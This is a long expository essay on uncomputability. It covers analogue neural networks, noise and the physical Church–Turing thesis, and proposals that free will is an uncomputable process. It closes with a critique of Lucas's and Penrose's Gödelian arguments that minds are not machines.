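Some neural networks use the same digit-by-digit process to answer uncomputable questions. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied networks of simple units that repeatedly add up one another's outputs, each multiplied by a number called a *weight*. Each unit's sum becomes its next output, except that sums below 0 become 0 and sums above 1 become 1. If all the weights are whole numbers, the network has only finitely many states. If they are fractions, it can simulate any Turing machine. If they can be any real numbers, it can compute functions that no Turing machine can.

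The extra power comes entirely from the weights. Like the bias of Ord and Kieu's coin, a single weight can hold all the answers to the halting problem in its digits. The network can read them without tosses by repeatedly multiplying the number and removing its first digit, much as the Bernoulli map does. If every weight is computable, a Turing machine can simulate the network. Even if a weight is uncomputable, a run of limited length uses only finitely many of its digits, so a network with an ordinary fraction for that weight could produce the same result.

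*A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) lists later work by Siegelmann and Jérémie Cabessa on "plastic" networks, whose weights change over time. These networks can also compute more than Turing machines can, but only if the sequence of changes contains uncomputable information. Training a network on a digital computer could not produce such weights, so they would have to come from nature.

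### How noise restores computability

Noise in real systems destroys the distant digits that these constructions use. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas study systems in which each step moves the state from *x* to *f*(*x*) and then shifts it at random by at most a small distance ε. Some computable systems on a line have no computable long-run distribution when there is no noise. Adding noise makes the long-run distributions computable for almost every value of ε, provided that *f* is computable and the possible states form a closed, bounded region of finite dimension. These distributions give the odds of finding the system in a given region, not its exact path.

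Noise limits a system's memory. In Moore's construction, the tape squares far from the head correspond to distant digits of the coordinates. Random shifts of about one part in a thousand scramble everything after about the tenth binary digit, so the system loses most of the tape. Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2019), in *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems*, define memory as the most information a system can carry from one moment to the next. For a point between 0 and 1 with noise of size ε, this is about log₂(1/ε) bits, or about ten bits in this example. They propose that memory limits what any physical system can compute, even if it runs for ever, and prove versions of this for several kinds of noisy system.

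Their theorems do not apply to every case. They mention a system that can simulate any Turing machine despite noise, because its states extend over an unlimited region, which lets it store unlimited information. Whether uncomputability survives also depends on the kind of change. *Robust non-computability of dynamical systems and computability of robust dynamical systems* (Graça and Zhong, 2023) constructs a smooth system with a stable resting point and shows that no algorithm can compute the set of starting points that lead to it, even if we slightly change the system's equations. Such a change alters the law once and leaves the motion deterministic, whereas noise disturbs every step.

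### The physical Church–Turing thesis

Copeland and colleagues distinguish three versions of the physical Church–Turing thesis, the first two of which come from the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini:

| Version | Claim |
|---|---|
| Modest | No physical computer can compute a function that a Turing machine cannot. |
| Bold | A Turing machine can simulate any physical system to any desired accuracy. |
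| Super-bold | A Turing machine can also answer every question about a physical system's behaviour, including its unlimited future. |

Lloyd's model of choice assumes the bold version. Undecidable spectral gaps and fluid paths would refute only the super-bold version, and only if nature contains such systems. Pour-El and Richards's wave would refute the bold version if its initial state could exist and counted as computable. It would not necessarily refute the modest version, because a system that is impossible to simulate can be used as a computer only if people can set its input and read its output. *Computing over the Reals* makes a similar point about systems that are merely hard to simulate.

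The main theoretical support for the modest version is a theorem that Turing's student Robin Gandy published in 1980. Gandy considered deterministic machines made of separate parts, with a minimum size for each part and a maximum speed for signals between them. He proved that such machines compute only what Turing machines can, even if any number of parts change at once. But the theorem does not cover analogue machines, and it assumes that each state follows from the one immediately before it.

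Some proposed machines violate that assumption. General relativity allows spacetimes in which one computer runs for ever while only an hour passes for another that can receive its signals. To solve the halting problem, the second computer writes "never stops" while the first runs the program being tested. If the program stops, the first sends a signal and the second changes its answer. After an hour, the answer is correct, even though the first computer has no last step from which it could follow. Supporters have proposed using a huge rotating black hole, but critics doubt that this is physically possible.

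Copeland and colleagues conclude that nobody knows whether the modest and bold versions are true, and they know of no empirical evidence against the bold version. It remains a hypothesis about nature, and success in simulating many systems cannot prove it for all of them. (The claim by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith that coping with the world may be non-computable, which Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, examines, is a separate challenge.)

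### Could uncomputable dynamics affect a decision?

Turing suggested in a 1951 radio lecture that a computer might be unable to simulate the brain because of quantum mechanics. Penrose goes further and expects an undiscovered physical theory to explain how the brain does something uncomputable. Copeland and colleagues regard this as a serious hypothesis but say there is "not a shred of empirical evidence" for it.

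The hypothesis requires the brain to have an uncomputable ingredient, either in its physical law or in some quantity such as the strength of a connection between nerve cells. The ingredient would also have to affect choices despite the noise in a warm brain. Suppose that a connection's strength has uncomputable digits, and that noise disturbs it by about one part in a thousand each time it acts. A single use then reveals about ten binary digits. Averaging over many uses reveals more, but each further digit takes four times as many uses, so a thousand uses a second for eighty years would add only about twenty digits, even if the strength never changed. A brain has a great many connections, but thirty digits from each is still a finite amount of information, which a program could store in a table.

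Chaos does not solve this problem. It could amplify the thirty-first digit until that digit determined a choice between tea and coffee, but it would also amplify the noise, which is much larger.

Braverman, Grigo and Rojas's theorem assumes that the noise-free law is computable, so it would not apply to an uncomputable law. But if noise leaves the brain with only finitely many distinguishable states, a finite table can list the odds of moving from each state to each of the others. With unlimited notebooks, the person would then be equivalent to a Turing machine with random steps. Only the exact values of the odds could be uncomputable, and the person could use them only if they stayed constant over an unlimited number of trials. Apart from such odds, uncomputable dynamics could systematically affect choices only if the brain could keep infinitely many states distinct despite the noise.

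## Can free choice be defined as an uncomputable process?

Penrose suspects that the brain does something uncomputable and expects future physics to explain it. In *Uncomputability and free will*, Chetan Nayakar and R. Srikanth go further and identify free will itself with an uncomputable process. They want a definition that libertarians can use, since libertarians have to explain how a choice can be neither determined nor random. They propose that the will is a third kind of causation, different from both determinism and chance.

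### Constraint, guidance and will

Nayakar and Srikanth represent an agent's physical state by a whole number, ρ, and describe two influences on the agent. The *constraint*, *C*, consists of desires, instincts and emotional tendencies. The *guidance*, *G*, is the agent's rational understanding of what each option would mean ethically, socially or financially. Both are computable, so a Turing machine can work out which option each favours in any state. For example, a café customer's constraint might favour coffee at four in the afternoon, while their guidance favours tea because coffee would keep them awake that night.

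A function φ combines the two recommendations and gives the agent's next state, which includes the choice:

ρ′ = φ(*C*(ρ), *G*(ρ)).

If φ is computable, an algorithm can calculate the result from the constraint and the guidance. Nayakar and Srikanth think this version suits compatibilists and hard determinists. They argue that libertarian free will must be able to follow the guidance and overcome the constraint, and that this requires φ to be uncomputable.

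φ can be uncomputable only if it has infinitely many possible inputs. If *C* and *G* returned only "tea" or "coffee", φ would be a table with four rows, which a program can store. So *C* and *G* have to return something richer, such as full descriptions of the state each would lead to. Suppose both descriptions include the number *n* of the present state. The customer could then follow the guidance if program *n* stops when run on its own text, and the constraint if it does not, in which case no algorithm would give the customer's choice in every state.

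The example shows that the model is consistent, but this customer resists coffee or gives in to it because of a fact about a computer program that is unrelated to willpower. Nayakar and Srikanth therefore need a reason to think that the function describing a person's *will* is uncomputable.

### Does the proof apply to any one agent?

Their reason is the theorem that no algorithm predicts every agent. They prove it in two ways, by reduction from the halting problem and with a diagonal agent. They introduce it with an informal argument about an agent who hears a prediction, believes it and deliberately falsifies it. A more detailed algorithm could allow for this reaction, but the agent could falsify the new prediction too.

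The uncomputability of φ is an assumption of the model, since neither argument proves it. The theorem is about the class of all agents, whereas φ describes one agent, and the agents in the proofs are programs. The informal argument concerns predictions that the agent gets to see, and two lines of code are enough for the lamp box to make those predictions false.

They avoid the contradiction by concluding that the predictor must run for ever when it is applied to the diagonal agent. But that agent waits for the predictor's answer before it acts, so it runs for ever too and never chooses anything.

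### The Saint and the Conscientious Criminal

To apply the model, Nayakar and Srikanth switch to probabilities. The agent has two options, and the state is now a pair (*p*, 1 − *p*) that gives the probability of each. *C* and *G* become tables of probabilities (matrices) that turn one such pair into another. The new state is

ρ′ = (α*G* + (1 − α)*C*)ρ,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the strength of the agent's free will.

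Suppose that the first option is good and the second evil, and that *G* always recommends the good and *C* always the evil. The probability of the good act is then

α*p* + α(1 − *p*) = α,

so the agent's initial leaning, *p*, makes no difference. A *Saint* has α = 1 and chooses the good with certainty. Nayakar and Srikanth conclude that people can be both predictable and free. A *Conscientious Criminal* has α = 0.5. This agent understands that the good act is better but often cannot overcome a criminal nature, and so does good half the time. For Nayakar and Srikanth, the randomness is a sign of weak free will, not of its absence. An agent with α = 0 always gives in to the constraint, and is as predictable as the Saint.

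This is a recognisable picture of weakness of will, but it doesn't involve uncomputability. The numbers 1, 0.5 and 0 are all computable. The Saint, the freest agent in the model, always does what *G* recommends, and *G* is computable by assumption, so an algorithm can produce all of the Saint's choices.

An earlier paper, *Quantum randomness and free will* (Nayakar and Srikanth, 2010), contains a possible reply. It compares a "Constantly Good Person" with a "Noble Robot", an algorithm that calculates the moral value of two acts and performs the good one. The two behave alike, but the person's brain first enters a quantum superposition of both acts, and the mind then steers it towards the good one. On this account, the person could have chosen the evil act but would not, whereas the robot had no alternative. The formula for the Saint does not express this difference, because it gives the evil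 act a probability of zero. The difference also depends on the superposition and the steering mind, neither of which has to be uncomputable.

The Conscientious Criminal raises the opposite problem, because the formula does not distinguish a struggling will from a coin toss. Calude, Kroon and Poznanovic (2016), in *Free will is compatible with randomness*, point out that people can intentionally toss a coin but cannot intentionally get heads. If α is the probability that conscience wins, the criminal is in the same position. The formula gives the probability of a good act but not how the criminal could bring one about.

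Nayakar and Srikanth add that α is in general uncomputable, though experiments could estimate it. An uncomputable α only gives the coin an unusual bias. Replacing it with its first ten decimal places would change the probability of a good act by less than one in ten billion. Over a lifetime of 2.92 million choices, the chance that this would alter even one of them is less than 1 in 3,000. Any control a person has over their conduct can hardly depend on the digits removed.

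One could instead read α as only a summary of how often the guidance wins, with the will deciding each case through φ. This reading preserves the idea of control, but control then depends entirely on φ, and the model does not explain how φ provides it.

### A third kind of causation?

Nayakar and Srikanth claim that free will is deterministic in a higher theory and effectively indeterministic within our own. Suppose someone's choices follow an uncomputable φ exactly. A theory that included an oracle for φ would determine every choice. Physicists limited to computable laws would never find one that fitted all the choices, and would probably describe them as random.

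This is probably not a third kind of causation. Penrose's toy universe is both determined and uncomputable, and *Uncomputability and free will* calls its own solution a kind of "uncomputable determinism". If φ fixes the act, the act is determined, whether or not our theories can express φ. In *Classical, Quantum and Biological Randomness as Relative Unpredictability*, Calude and Longo propose that randomness is always relative to a theory and a method of measurement. On their view, the same choice could be random relative to our physics and determined relative to a richer theory, without belonging to a new category.

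Nayakar and Srikanth also hold that the will must be "extra-physical", and give two arguments. One uses the law of large numbers. If physics assigns fixed probabilities to a person's acts, the average over many acts will almost certainly be close to the expected value. They see this as a "probability pressure" that restricts the person in the long run. They conclude that a free will must be able to cause deviations from the physical probabilities, and so cannot be part of the physics that sets them.

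The same objection applies to the paper's own model. If a Conscientious Criminal faces 10,000 dilemmas, there is about a 95% chance that the share of good acts will be between 49% and 51%. A fixed α restricts the criminal just as much as a fixed physical probability would. The law of large numbers also doesn't affect individual choices, since a coin that has landed heads ten times is no more likely to land tails next.

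The other argument is that, if all the directly accessible physical properties of an agent are computable, an uncomputable will must come from elsewhere. But nobody knows whether physics is computable, as Copeland and colleagues stress, and an uncomputable law of nature would be as physical as any other. Chance can also produce uncomputable sequences without a mind. Calude and colleagues describe a quantum experiment that would yield a "highly incomputable" sequence if repeated forever. Something physical can also be inaccessible, like Aaronson's freebits, which are ordinary quantum states that nobody could measure without disturbing them.

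According to the 2010 paper, an extra-physical will would also conflict with known physics. In the paper's model, the brain presents the mind with a superposition of the available acts, the intellect evaluates them, and the mind collapses the superposition to the chosen act. The mind can select only acts to which quantum mechanics gives a positive probability, but it can make one of them certain. In general this violates the conservation of energy and the Born rule, which gives the probabilities of measurement results. It also conflicts in principle with special relativity. Nayakar and Srikanth suggest that the violations are so small that the brain's noise hides them.

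*A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (2022), by Blum and Blum, likewise defines free will as the ability to violate physics, and concludes that a deterministic world contains none. Nayakar and Srikanth conclude instead that, if libertarian free will exists, physics does not cover everything. Neither conclusion establishes whether people have such an ability.

### An infinite series of wills

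If a higher theory determines the will, an incompatibilist can raise the old dilemma again for that theory. *Gödel, Tarski, Turing and the conundrum of free will* (Nayakar and Srikanth, 2014) calls this the "strong free will paradox". The will causes deviations from physical law, but a higher law may govern those deviations. If that law is deterministic, the agent is not free in an absolute sense, and if it is probabilistic, the deviations are left to chance.

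Nayakar and Srikanth respond by making the series of laws infinite. A second set of laws sits above the laws of physics, and its objects cause deviations from physics. The objects of a third set cause deviations from the second, and so on. An agent has *absolute* free will if the series never ends. They propose that each level corresponds to a step in the hierarchy of oracle machines, so that a free choice would be "not just uncomputable, but infinitely so".

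Nayakar and Srikanth compare this with the logician Alfred Tarski's work on truth. The sentence "This statement is false" is true if it is false and false if it is true. Tarski showed that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences, because one could then construct a sentence like this in it. The definition requires a richer language, called a *metalanguage*, and defining truth for the metalanguage requires a still richer one. They think free will is similar, because the freedom appears in one theory but the control appears only in the theory above it.

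The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Tarski derived a contradiction from the assumption that a language defines its own truth, but Nayakar and Srikanth derive none from the assumption that physics governs the will. Second, nothing in Tarski's hierarchy is undetermined, since every sentence of arithmetic is already true or false even though arithmetic cannot define its own truth.

*The concept of free will as an infinite metatheoretic recursion* (Hashim and Srikanth, 2015) describes the levels in psychological terms. Suppose Alice's will inclines her to give Bob a present. A deeper will, her wish to help him, selected that inclination, and a still deeper one, her wish for the good of people she likes, selected the wish to help. The *prime intent* is the choice that would result if the deepest will acted without interference. It passes down through infinitely many levels, and preferences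 at each level can distort it. A person is free to the extent that the final choice agrees with the prime intent. Hashim and Srikanth measure this agreement by a correlation between −1, for someone completely ruled by their material nature, and +1.

They suggest that the prime intent is computable and that the result becomes harder to compute at each level below it. The choices of people with little free will are then highly uncomputable, while a person with perfect free will carries out a computable intention. This agrees with what the formula implied about the Saint, but it undermines the original definition. If stronger free will makes choices more computable, uncomputability looks more like a result of interference than what makes a choice free.

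Their reason for linking the levels to uncomputability is also weak. They argue that, if the outcome were computable, the process would not have needed to happen physically. But a computable process also has to happen to produce a result, and there may be no quicker way to find out the result.

The regress does not remove the dilemma either. Hashim and Srikanth accept that an agent with any finite number of levels is deterministic as a whole, because the highest will fixes the one below it, and so on down to the act. Their formula for the infinite case likewise starts from a preference at an "infinite-th" level and derives the choice from that preference and all the lower ones. This raises the question of whether anything fixes the preference at the infinite level. Without such a level, each will would still have a cause in the next, and the levels together would fully determine the choice.

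Hashim and Srikanth use the levels to rank different kinds of agent:

| Agent | What it has |
|---|---|
| Classical AI | Determinism |
| Quantum AI | Physical chance, without will |
| Plants and animals without a central nervous system | Freedom up to some finite level |
| Animals with a central nervous system | Freedom at every level |
| Humans | Freedom at every level, and reason |

They summarise the top of the table as "Freedom + reason = free will". The ranking depends on their assumption that brains contain a "free-will oracle", probably in the prefrontal cortex in humans, and AI systems do not. They offer no independent evidence for this. An AI system that always chose the most rational act would behave exactly like a human with a perfect score, but would still be in the bottom row.

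### Does an oracle make an agent freer?

If an oracle's answers determine what a customer orders, the order is as fixed as it would be if a program determined it. It is hard to see why the customer would be freer just because no algorithm could replace the oracle.

A defender of Nayakar and Srikanth could reply that the customer is an oracle rather than someone who consults one. On this view, the uncomputable function describes the customer's own will, and nothing simpler could replace it. This builds on Krumm and Müller's idea of computational sourcehood, on which a computer could predict the breakfast of John the cook only by running a copy of him. If John's will were uncomputable, no computer could contain a copy that matched him in every situation, so his choices would come from him alone.

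This is the best case for the proposal, because it explains why uncomputability might matter to an agent as well as to an observer. But it doesn't show that John has alternatives, only that he is irreplaceable. An incompatibilist will object that φ and John's state allowed only one breakfast. A compatibilist who accepts Krumm and Müller's argument already regards a computable John as the source of his acts.

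### Free will without uncomputability

In a survey of professional philosophers, almost 60% described themselves as compatibilists. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) gives an account of free will that requires neither uncomputability nor unpredictability. It sets three conditions: the agent must act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, it must have alternative courses of action, and its intentions must make the difference to what it does. For example, someone's intention to vote yes makes the difference to their raising a hand if they would not raise it without the intention, and would raise it with it in similar circumstances.

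Unlike some compatibilists, List insists on real alternatives, and he reconciles them with determinism by distinguishing levels of description. Suppose a customer is thirsty and undecided at four o'clock, and that this is compatible with two exact brain states, one of which leads to tea and the other to coffee. Only one order is possible given the exact brain state, but both are possible given only the customer's beliefs, desires and other features that matter for explaining people as agents. The same system can therefore be deterministic at the level of cells and indeterministic at the level of agency.

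Like List, Nayakar and Srikanth combine determinism at one level with indeterminism at another. In their model, choices look open in the physical theory but are fixed in a higher theory that contains more information, whereas List takes choices to be fixed in the physical details and open at a higher level that contains less.

An incompatibilist may object that List's alternatives only reflect a lack of detail, since the exact brain state still allows only one order. List answers that our best explanations of human behaviour treat people as choosing between options, and that this is evidence that the options are real, just as the success of theories of gravity is evidence for gravity. He does not ascribe free will to a thermostat or a simple chess program, because we can explain them equally well without treating them as agents. A more complex AI system could qualify, even if its algorithms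 are deterministic. Whether List's alternatives are enough for freedom depends on whether one thinks the physical details take the choice away from the agent, and an uncomputable φ would not settle that question.

List also rejects the idea that free choices must be unpredictable. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but he still chooses it. Doyle, by contrast, infers free will from unpredictability. He argues that a system can be fundamentally unpredictable if it can treat programs as data, has potential access to unlimited memory, and can carry out negation. People have all three features, so he concludes that they are very likely unpredictable and therefore have free will. But a laptop also has these features if someone keeps adding storage, and few people would call it free.

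### Clech's route from agency to prediction

In *Computational free will as global selection*, the French researcher Jérôme Clech (2026) also tries to connect free choice with limits on algorithms, by making unpredictability part of the definition. One of the definition's six conditions is that no algorithm can predict the choice in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

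Clech's September 2026 paper on substantive agency avoids this shortcut by defining agency without mentioning algorithms. Two of its conditions are those John the cook had to meet: earlier causes must leave the outcome open, and the act must be the first thing to single it out. The agent's history must also restrict the options but leave at least two, and the outcome must be attributable to the agent, not to an outside intervention or an independent source of chance.

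Clech states that no limit on algorithms follows from this definition alone. To derive one, the paper adds two premises:

1. *Passive-extension invariance:* adding a device that reads the situation without influencing the agent cannot change the status of the act.
2. *Effective deployment:* any algorithm that predicts the choices exactly in polynomial time could in principle run on such a device.

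Suppose a fast algorithm predicts a customer's order in every possible situation. By the second premise, we could install it in the café. The waiter might then read "tea" on a screen before the customer orders, and say nothing. Clech's account of a free act requires the order to be the first event that singles out tea, and now the prediction on the screen comes first. But the device did not influence the customer, so by the first premise the order must still be the first such event. This is a contradiction, so no such algorithm exists.

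Clech concludes that if the situations also form an infinite family with uniform finite descriptions, the choices are either uncomputable or computable but not in polynomial time. The argument therefore does not show that free choice is uncomputable.

A further premise rules out the uncomputable case. The premise is that every choice leaves a short record that an algorithm can check quickly, and that it is mathematically impossible for a record of any other choice to pass. Ordinary receipts and digital signatures would not meet this second condition. A program could then try every possible record until one passed and read off the choice, so free choice would be computable, though the search might take exponentially long. Under these assumptions Clech also derives P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

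The first two premises are both open to challenge. Clech's definition makes an act's status depend on what information is already available, so a new source of information should be expected to change that status. Clech acknowledges that if an exact predictor could be installed, we would have to give up either the invariance or the idea that the act comes first. The second premise leaves out the time available. An algorithm that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, but for an input of 1,000 bits it needs 10³⁰⁰ steps, far too many to finish before the choice is made. If we let *every* algorithm run on the device, however slow, the same reasoning would make free choice uncomputable. The speed limit in the theorem therefore comes entirely from the second premise.

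Clech does not claim to prove that people meet these conditions. The definition also assumes that the outcome belongs to the agent, which is what a libertarian most needs to explain.

For the uncomputable case, *Ontological free will as incompressible information adjunction* (Clech, 2026) adds the assumption that an agent's choices are *incompressible*. This means that any program that produces the first *n* yes-or-no choices, using only what was known before each one, must be at least *n* − *c* bits long, where *c* is the same for every *n*. The choices can therefore hardly be specified more briefly than by listing them. No program can predict them all, because its length is fixed and the list would eventually be much longer.

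Clech proves that such sequences exist by showing that tosses of a fair coin produce them. For *c* = 10, the chance that an endless series of tosses qualifies is at least 1,023 in 1,024. Although a coin can meet the assumption, anyone with steady habits fails it, including the Saint, who always chooses the good. If a customer orders tea nine times out of ten, for example, a program can encode 1,000 orders in roughly 470 bits, and the saving grows with further orders.

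## Do Gödel's theorems show that human judgement is not algorithmic?

Nayakar and Srikanth assume that the will is uncomputable. Earlier writers tried to prove that at least one human ability is uncomputable, using two theorems about mathematical proof that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. If mathematicians can recognise truths that no algorithm can establish, then human judgement is not algorithmic in mathematics, and perhaps not elsewhere either.

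### The incompleteness theorems

A *formal system* is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, stated precisely enough that a program can check any proof. The standard example is *Peano arithmetic*, which covers the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation.

Gödel gave every sentence and proof a code number, so that sentences about numbers can also describe proofs. For any system *F* that includes basic arithmetic, he constructed a sentence *G* that is true exactly when *F* does not prove *G*. Suppose that *F* proved *G*. *F* could then check this proof, and so prove that a proof of *G* exists, which contradicts *G*. So if *F* is consistent, it does not prove *G*, and *G* is therefore true. This is the first incompleteness theorem. (Showing that *F* does not prove the negation of *G* either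 takes a slightly stronger assumption than consistency.)

The second theorem concerns the sentence Con(*F*), which states that no number encodes a proof in *F* of a contradiction such as 0 = 1. If *F* is consistent, it does not prove Con(*F*). Peano arithmetic proves that *G* and Con(*F*) are equivalent. Both theorems assume that *F* is consistent, so anyone who wants to conclude that *G* is true must first know that *F* is consistent.

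Gödel's theorems apply to computers because a program can list all the theorems of a formal system by checking every possible proof. Conversely, any program that prints arithmetical sentences corresponds to a formal system.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues that the first theorem proves that minds are not machines. Suppose someone claims that a particular machine is a complete model of Lucas's mind. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. But Lucas can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true, so the machine does not model his mind. Adding the sentence to the machine's axioms only produces a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences has one of its own, because the rule for adding them is part of its program.

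Turing had objected to arguments of this kind in 1950. He argued that a person who outdoes one machine has won only a petty triumph, because some other machine can produce the sentence that the first could not. Lucas replies that he does not claim to be better than all machines, and has to show only that he differs from each machine offered as a model of him. This is the right form for an argument that a particular agent is not an algorithm, and it avoids the mistake of inferring this from the fact that no algorithm predicts everyone. Whether it succeeds depends on whether Lucas can always see that the sentence the machine cannot produce is true.

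Lucas applied the argument to freedom in *The Freedom of the Will* (1970). Swinburne's *John Lucas* (2022) divides the book's reasoning into two stages. First, Lucas argues that if physical laws determine everything about a person, then the person starts with a finite number of beliefs and draws definite types of inference from them. A formal system could then model the person's reasoning, with the beliefs as its axioms and the types of inference as its rules. Second, he uses Gödel's theorem to argue that no such system exists. Lucas was an incompatibilist, so he took this to remove perhaps the most compelling argument against human freedom. He also allowed the machine modelling the person to choose at random between steps that do not lead to a contradiction, so the argument would rule out both deterministic and coin-tossing computers as models of human reasoning.

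The first stage assumes that a determined mind must be computable. This does not follow, because Penrose's toy universe is deterministic but uncomputable. Physical law might determine all of Lucas's reasoning even if no formal system could model it.

### Does anyone know that the machine is consistent?

Lucas (2003), in *The Gödelian Argument*, recalls first explaining the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who objected that Lucas could know the Gödel sentence was true only if he knew the machine was consistent.

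*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner 2018) gives an example of how much Lucas would have to know. It adds the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. If the hypothesis were false, a finite calculation could show this, and the system would contain a contradiction. The system is therefore consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. In 2018 nobody knew whether it was true, so nobody could see whether the system's Gödel sentence was true. Someone who could always tell whether a system is consistent could also tell whether any given program runs for ever, which would solve the halting problem. Lucas cannot assume that people have this ability, because that is what he wants to prove.

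Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. Lucas answers that an inconsistent formal system proves every sentence, whereas people reject many sentences and try to correct their contradictions. He compares human inconsistencies to occasional malfunctions. The comparison is a reasonable description of people, but it does not show that any particular machine is consistent.

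In his later paper, Lucas asks anyone who proposes a model of his mind whether the model can prove its own Gödel sentence. If the answer is yes, the model is inconsistent, and Lucas rejects it. If the answer is no, the model must be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything. Lucas then knows that the sentence is true. But the answer "no" is equivalent to the Gödel sentence, so Lucas learns that the sentence is true only because his opponent has told him so. An opponent who does not know the answer can decline to give one.

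The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that Gödel's theorem allows a person to be a machine as long as the person cannot find out which one. Lucas thinks it must be possible in principle to find out, perhaps with help from other mathematicians and computers. Yet a complete printout of the program would not be enough, because we might still be unable to tell whether it was consistent, even if it were as short as the axioms in Koellner's example, which fit on a page. Swinburne concludes that Lucas established only that we cannot know that any particular program generates everything some person can know, although such a program may exist.

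### Penrose's first version

Penrose published a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He applies it to the whole community of mathematicians, and uses the halting problem instead of Gödel's sentence:

1. Suppose that an algorithm *A* contains all the methods by which mathematicians can establish that a program never stops. Given a program *q* and an input *n*, *A* stops only if it has established that *q* runs for ever on *n*.
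2. Suppose that mathematicians know that *A* is *sound*, meaning that it never establishes anything false.
3. Running *A* on the pair (*n*, *n*) is itself something a program can do with the input *n*. Let *k* be the number of that program.
4. If *A* stopped on (*k*, *k*), program *k* would run for ever on *k*, because *A* is sound. But running program *k* on *k* just means running *A* on (*k*, *k*), so it would also stop. This is a contradiction, so *A* does not stop on (*k*, *k*), and program *k* runs for ever on *k*.
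5. Mathematicians can follow this reasoning, so they can establish something that *A* cannot. *A* therefore does not contain all their methods.

The argument shows that premises 1 and 2 cannot both be true. Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm. They might still use an unsound algorithm, or a sound one that they cannot know is sound.

The logician Solomon Feferman found many technical errors in Penrose's 1994 book. For example, his *Penrose's Gödelian argument* corrects the claim that adding the sentence Con(*F*) to a consistent system *F* always gives another consistent system. The counterexample is Peano arithmetic with the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. By the second theorem, this system is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. If we add the sentence stating that the new system is consistent, the result proves both that Peano arithmetic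 is consistent and that it is not. A consistent machine can therefore have a false axiom that prevents it from accepting its own Gödel sentence.

Feferman thinks Penrose could correct these errors without changing his main case. He also finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but says Penrose's argument does nothing to support that view.

### Machines that make mistakes

Turing said in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society that theorems like Gödel's limit machines that never make mistakes, but not the intelligence of a machine that is allowed to make them.

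A program can work through the list of all programs, asserting that each one runs for ever, while also running them all a few steps at a time and withdrawing its assertion whenever one stops. It eventually withdraws every false assertion and keeps every true one. A system is consistent exactly when a search for a contradiction in it runs for ever, so this program permanently asserts the consistency of every consistent system. No infallible algorithm can do that. However, nobody can tell in general which of the program's assertions are final.

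Lucas considers a similar machine, proposed by the logician Hartley Rogers, which adopts unproved axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. He replies that Gödel's method still applies if the machine follows definite rules. But he says in a footnote that the method requires the added axioms to be *recursively enumerable*, which means that an algorithm can list them. An algorithm can list everything the program above ever asserts, including its mistakes, but no algorithm can list only the assertions it never withdraws, so Gödel's theorem does not apply to those. Mathematicians also publish mistakes and retract them, so this program may resemble them more closely than a formal system does.

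### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. Imagine an idealised mathematician who has unlimited time and memory and proves only truths. Gödel argued that at least one of these statements must hold:

- No machine proves exactly the sentences that the idealised mathematician can prove.
- There are mathematical truths that the idealised mathematician can never prove.

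To see why, suppose the first statement is false, so that some machine *F* proves exactly what the mathematician can. Everything *F* proves is then true, so *F* is consistent. By the second theorem, Con(*F*) is a truth that *F* does not prove. The mathematician cannot prove it either, so the second statement is true.

Gödel called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact". He believed the first statement was true and the second false, but did not think he could prove it. He hoped a proof would become possible once logicians resolved the paradoxes about concepts that can apply to themselves, such as truth.

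Koellner makes the discussion precise in a formal system called EAT, which combines arithmetic with axioms for truth and for what the idealised mathematician can prove. The axioms are generous. For example, the mathematician knows every truth of elementary logic, including those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. The logician William Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction in this system. He and Timothy Carlson also determined which claims about machines are compatible with it:

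| Claim | Compatible with EAT? |
|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly what the mathematician can prove. | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The mathematician knows that some machine does. | Yes (Carlson) |
| The mathematician knows of a particular machine that it does. | No (Reinhardt) |

The first two results confirm Benacerraf's suggestion and strengthen it. Under the axioms of EAT, the idealised mathematician could be a machine, and even know this, but could not know which machine. No argument from these axioms alone can therefore show that the mathematician is not a machine. Koellner suspects that Lucas and Penrose confused the claim that the mathematician can know which machine he is, which is refutable, with the claim that he is a machine, which is not.

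### Penrose's second version

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a new argument, in which the mathematician doesn't need to examine a machine to find out whether it is sound:

1. The mathematician knows that everything she can establish is true.
2. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the system *F* captures everything she can establish. Call this supposition "I am *F*".
3. Let *F*′ be *F* with the additional axiom "I am *F*". If the supposition is true, *F* is sound by premise 1, and so is *F*′.
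4. The mathematician can therefore conclude, from the supposition, that the Gödel sentence of *F*′ is true.
5. But *F*′ contains everything she can conclude from the supposition, and it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
6. This is a contradiction, so she is not *F*. The same reasoning applies to every other formal system.

The weak point is premise 1. It covers statements about what the mathematician herself can establish, and this can lead to a contradiction even if we assume nothing about machines. Let *S* be the sentence "The mathematician can never establish *S*". If she established *S*, it would be true by premise 1, so she could not have established it. She therefore cannot establish *S*, so *S* is true. But she can follow this reasoning, so she can establish *S*. The contradiction in Penrose's argument may therefore come from premise 1 rather than from the assumption that she is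 a machine.

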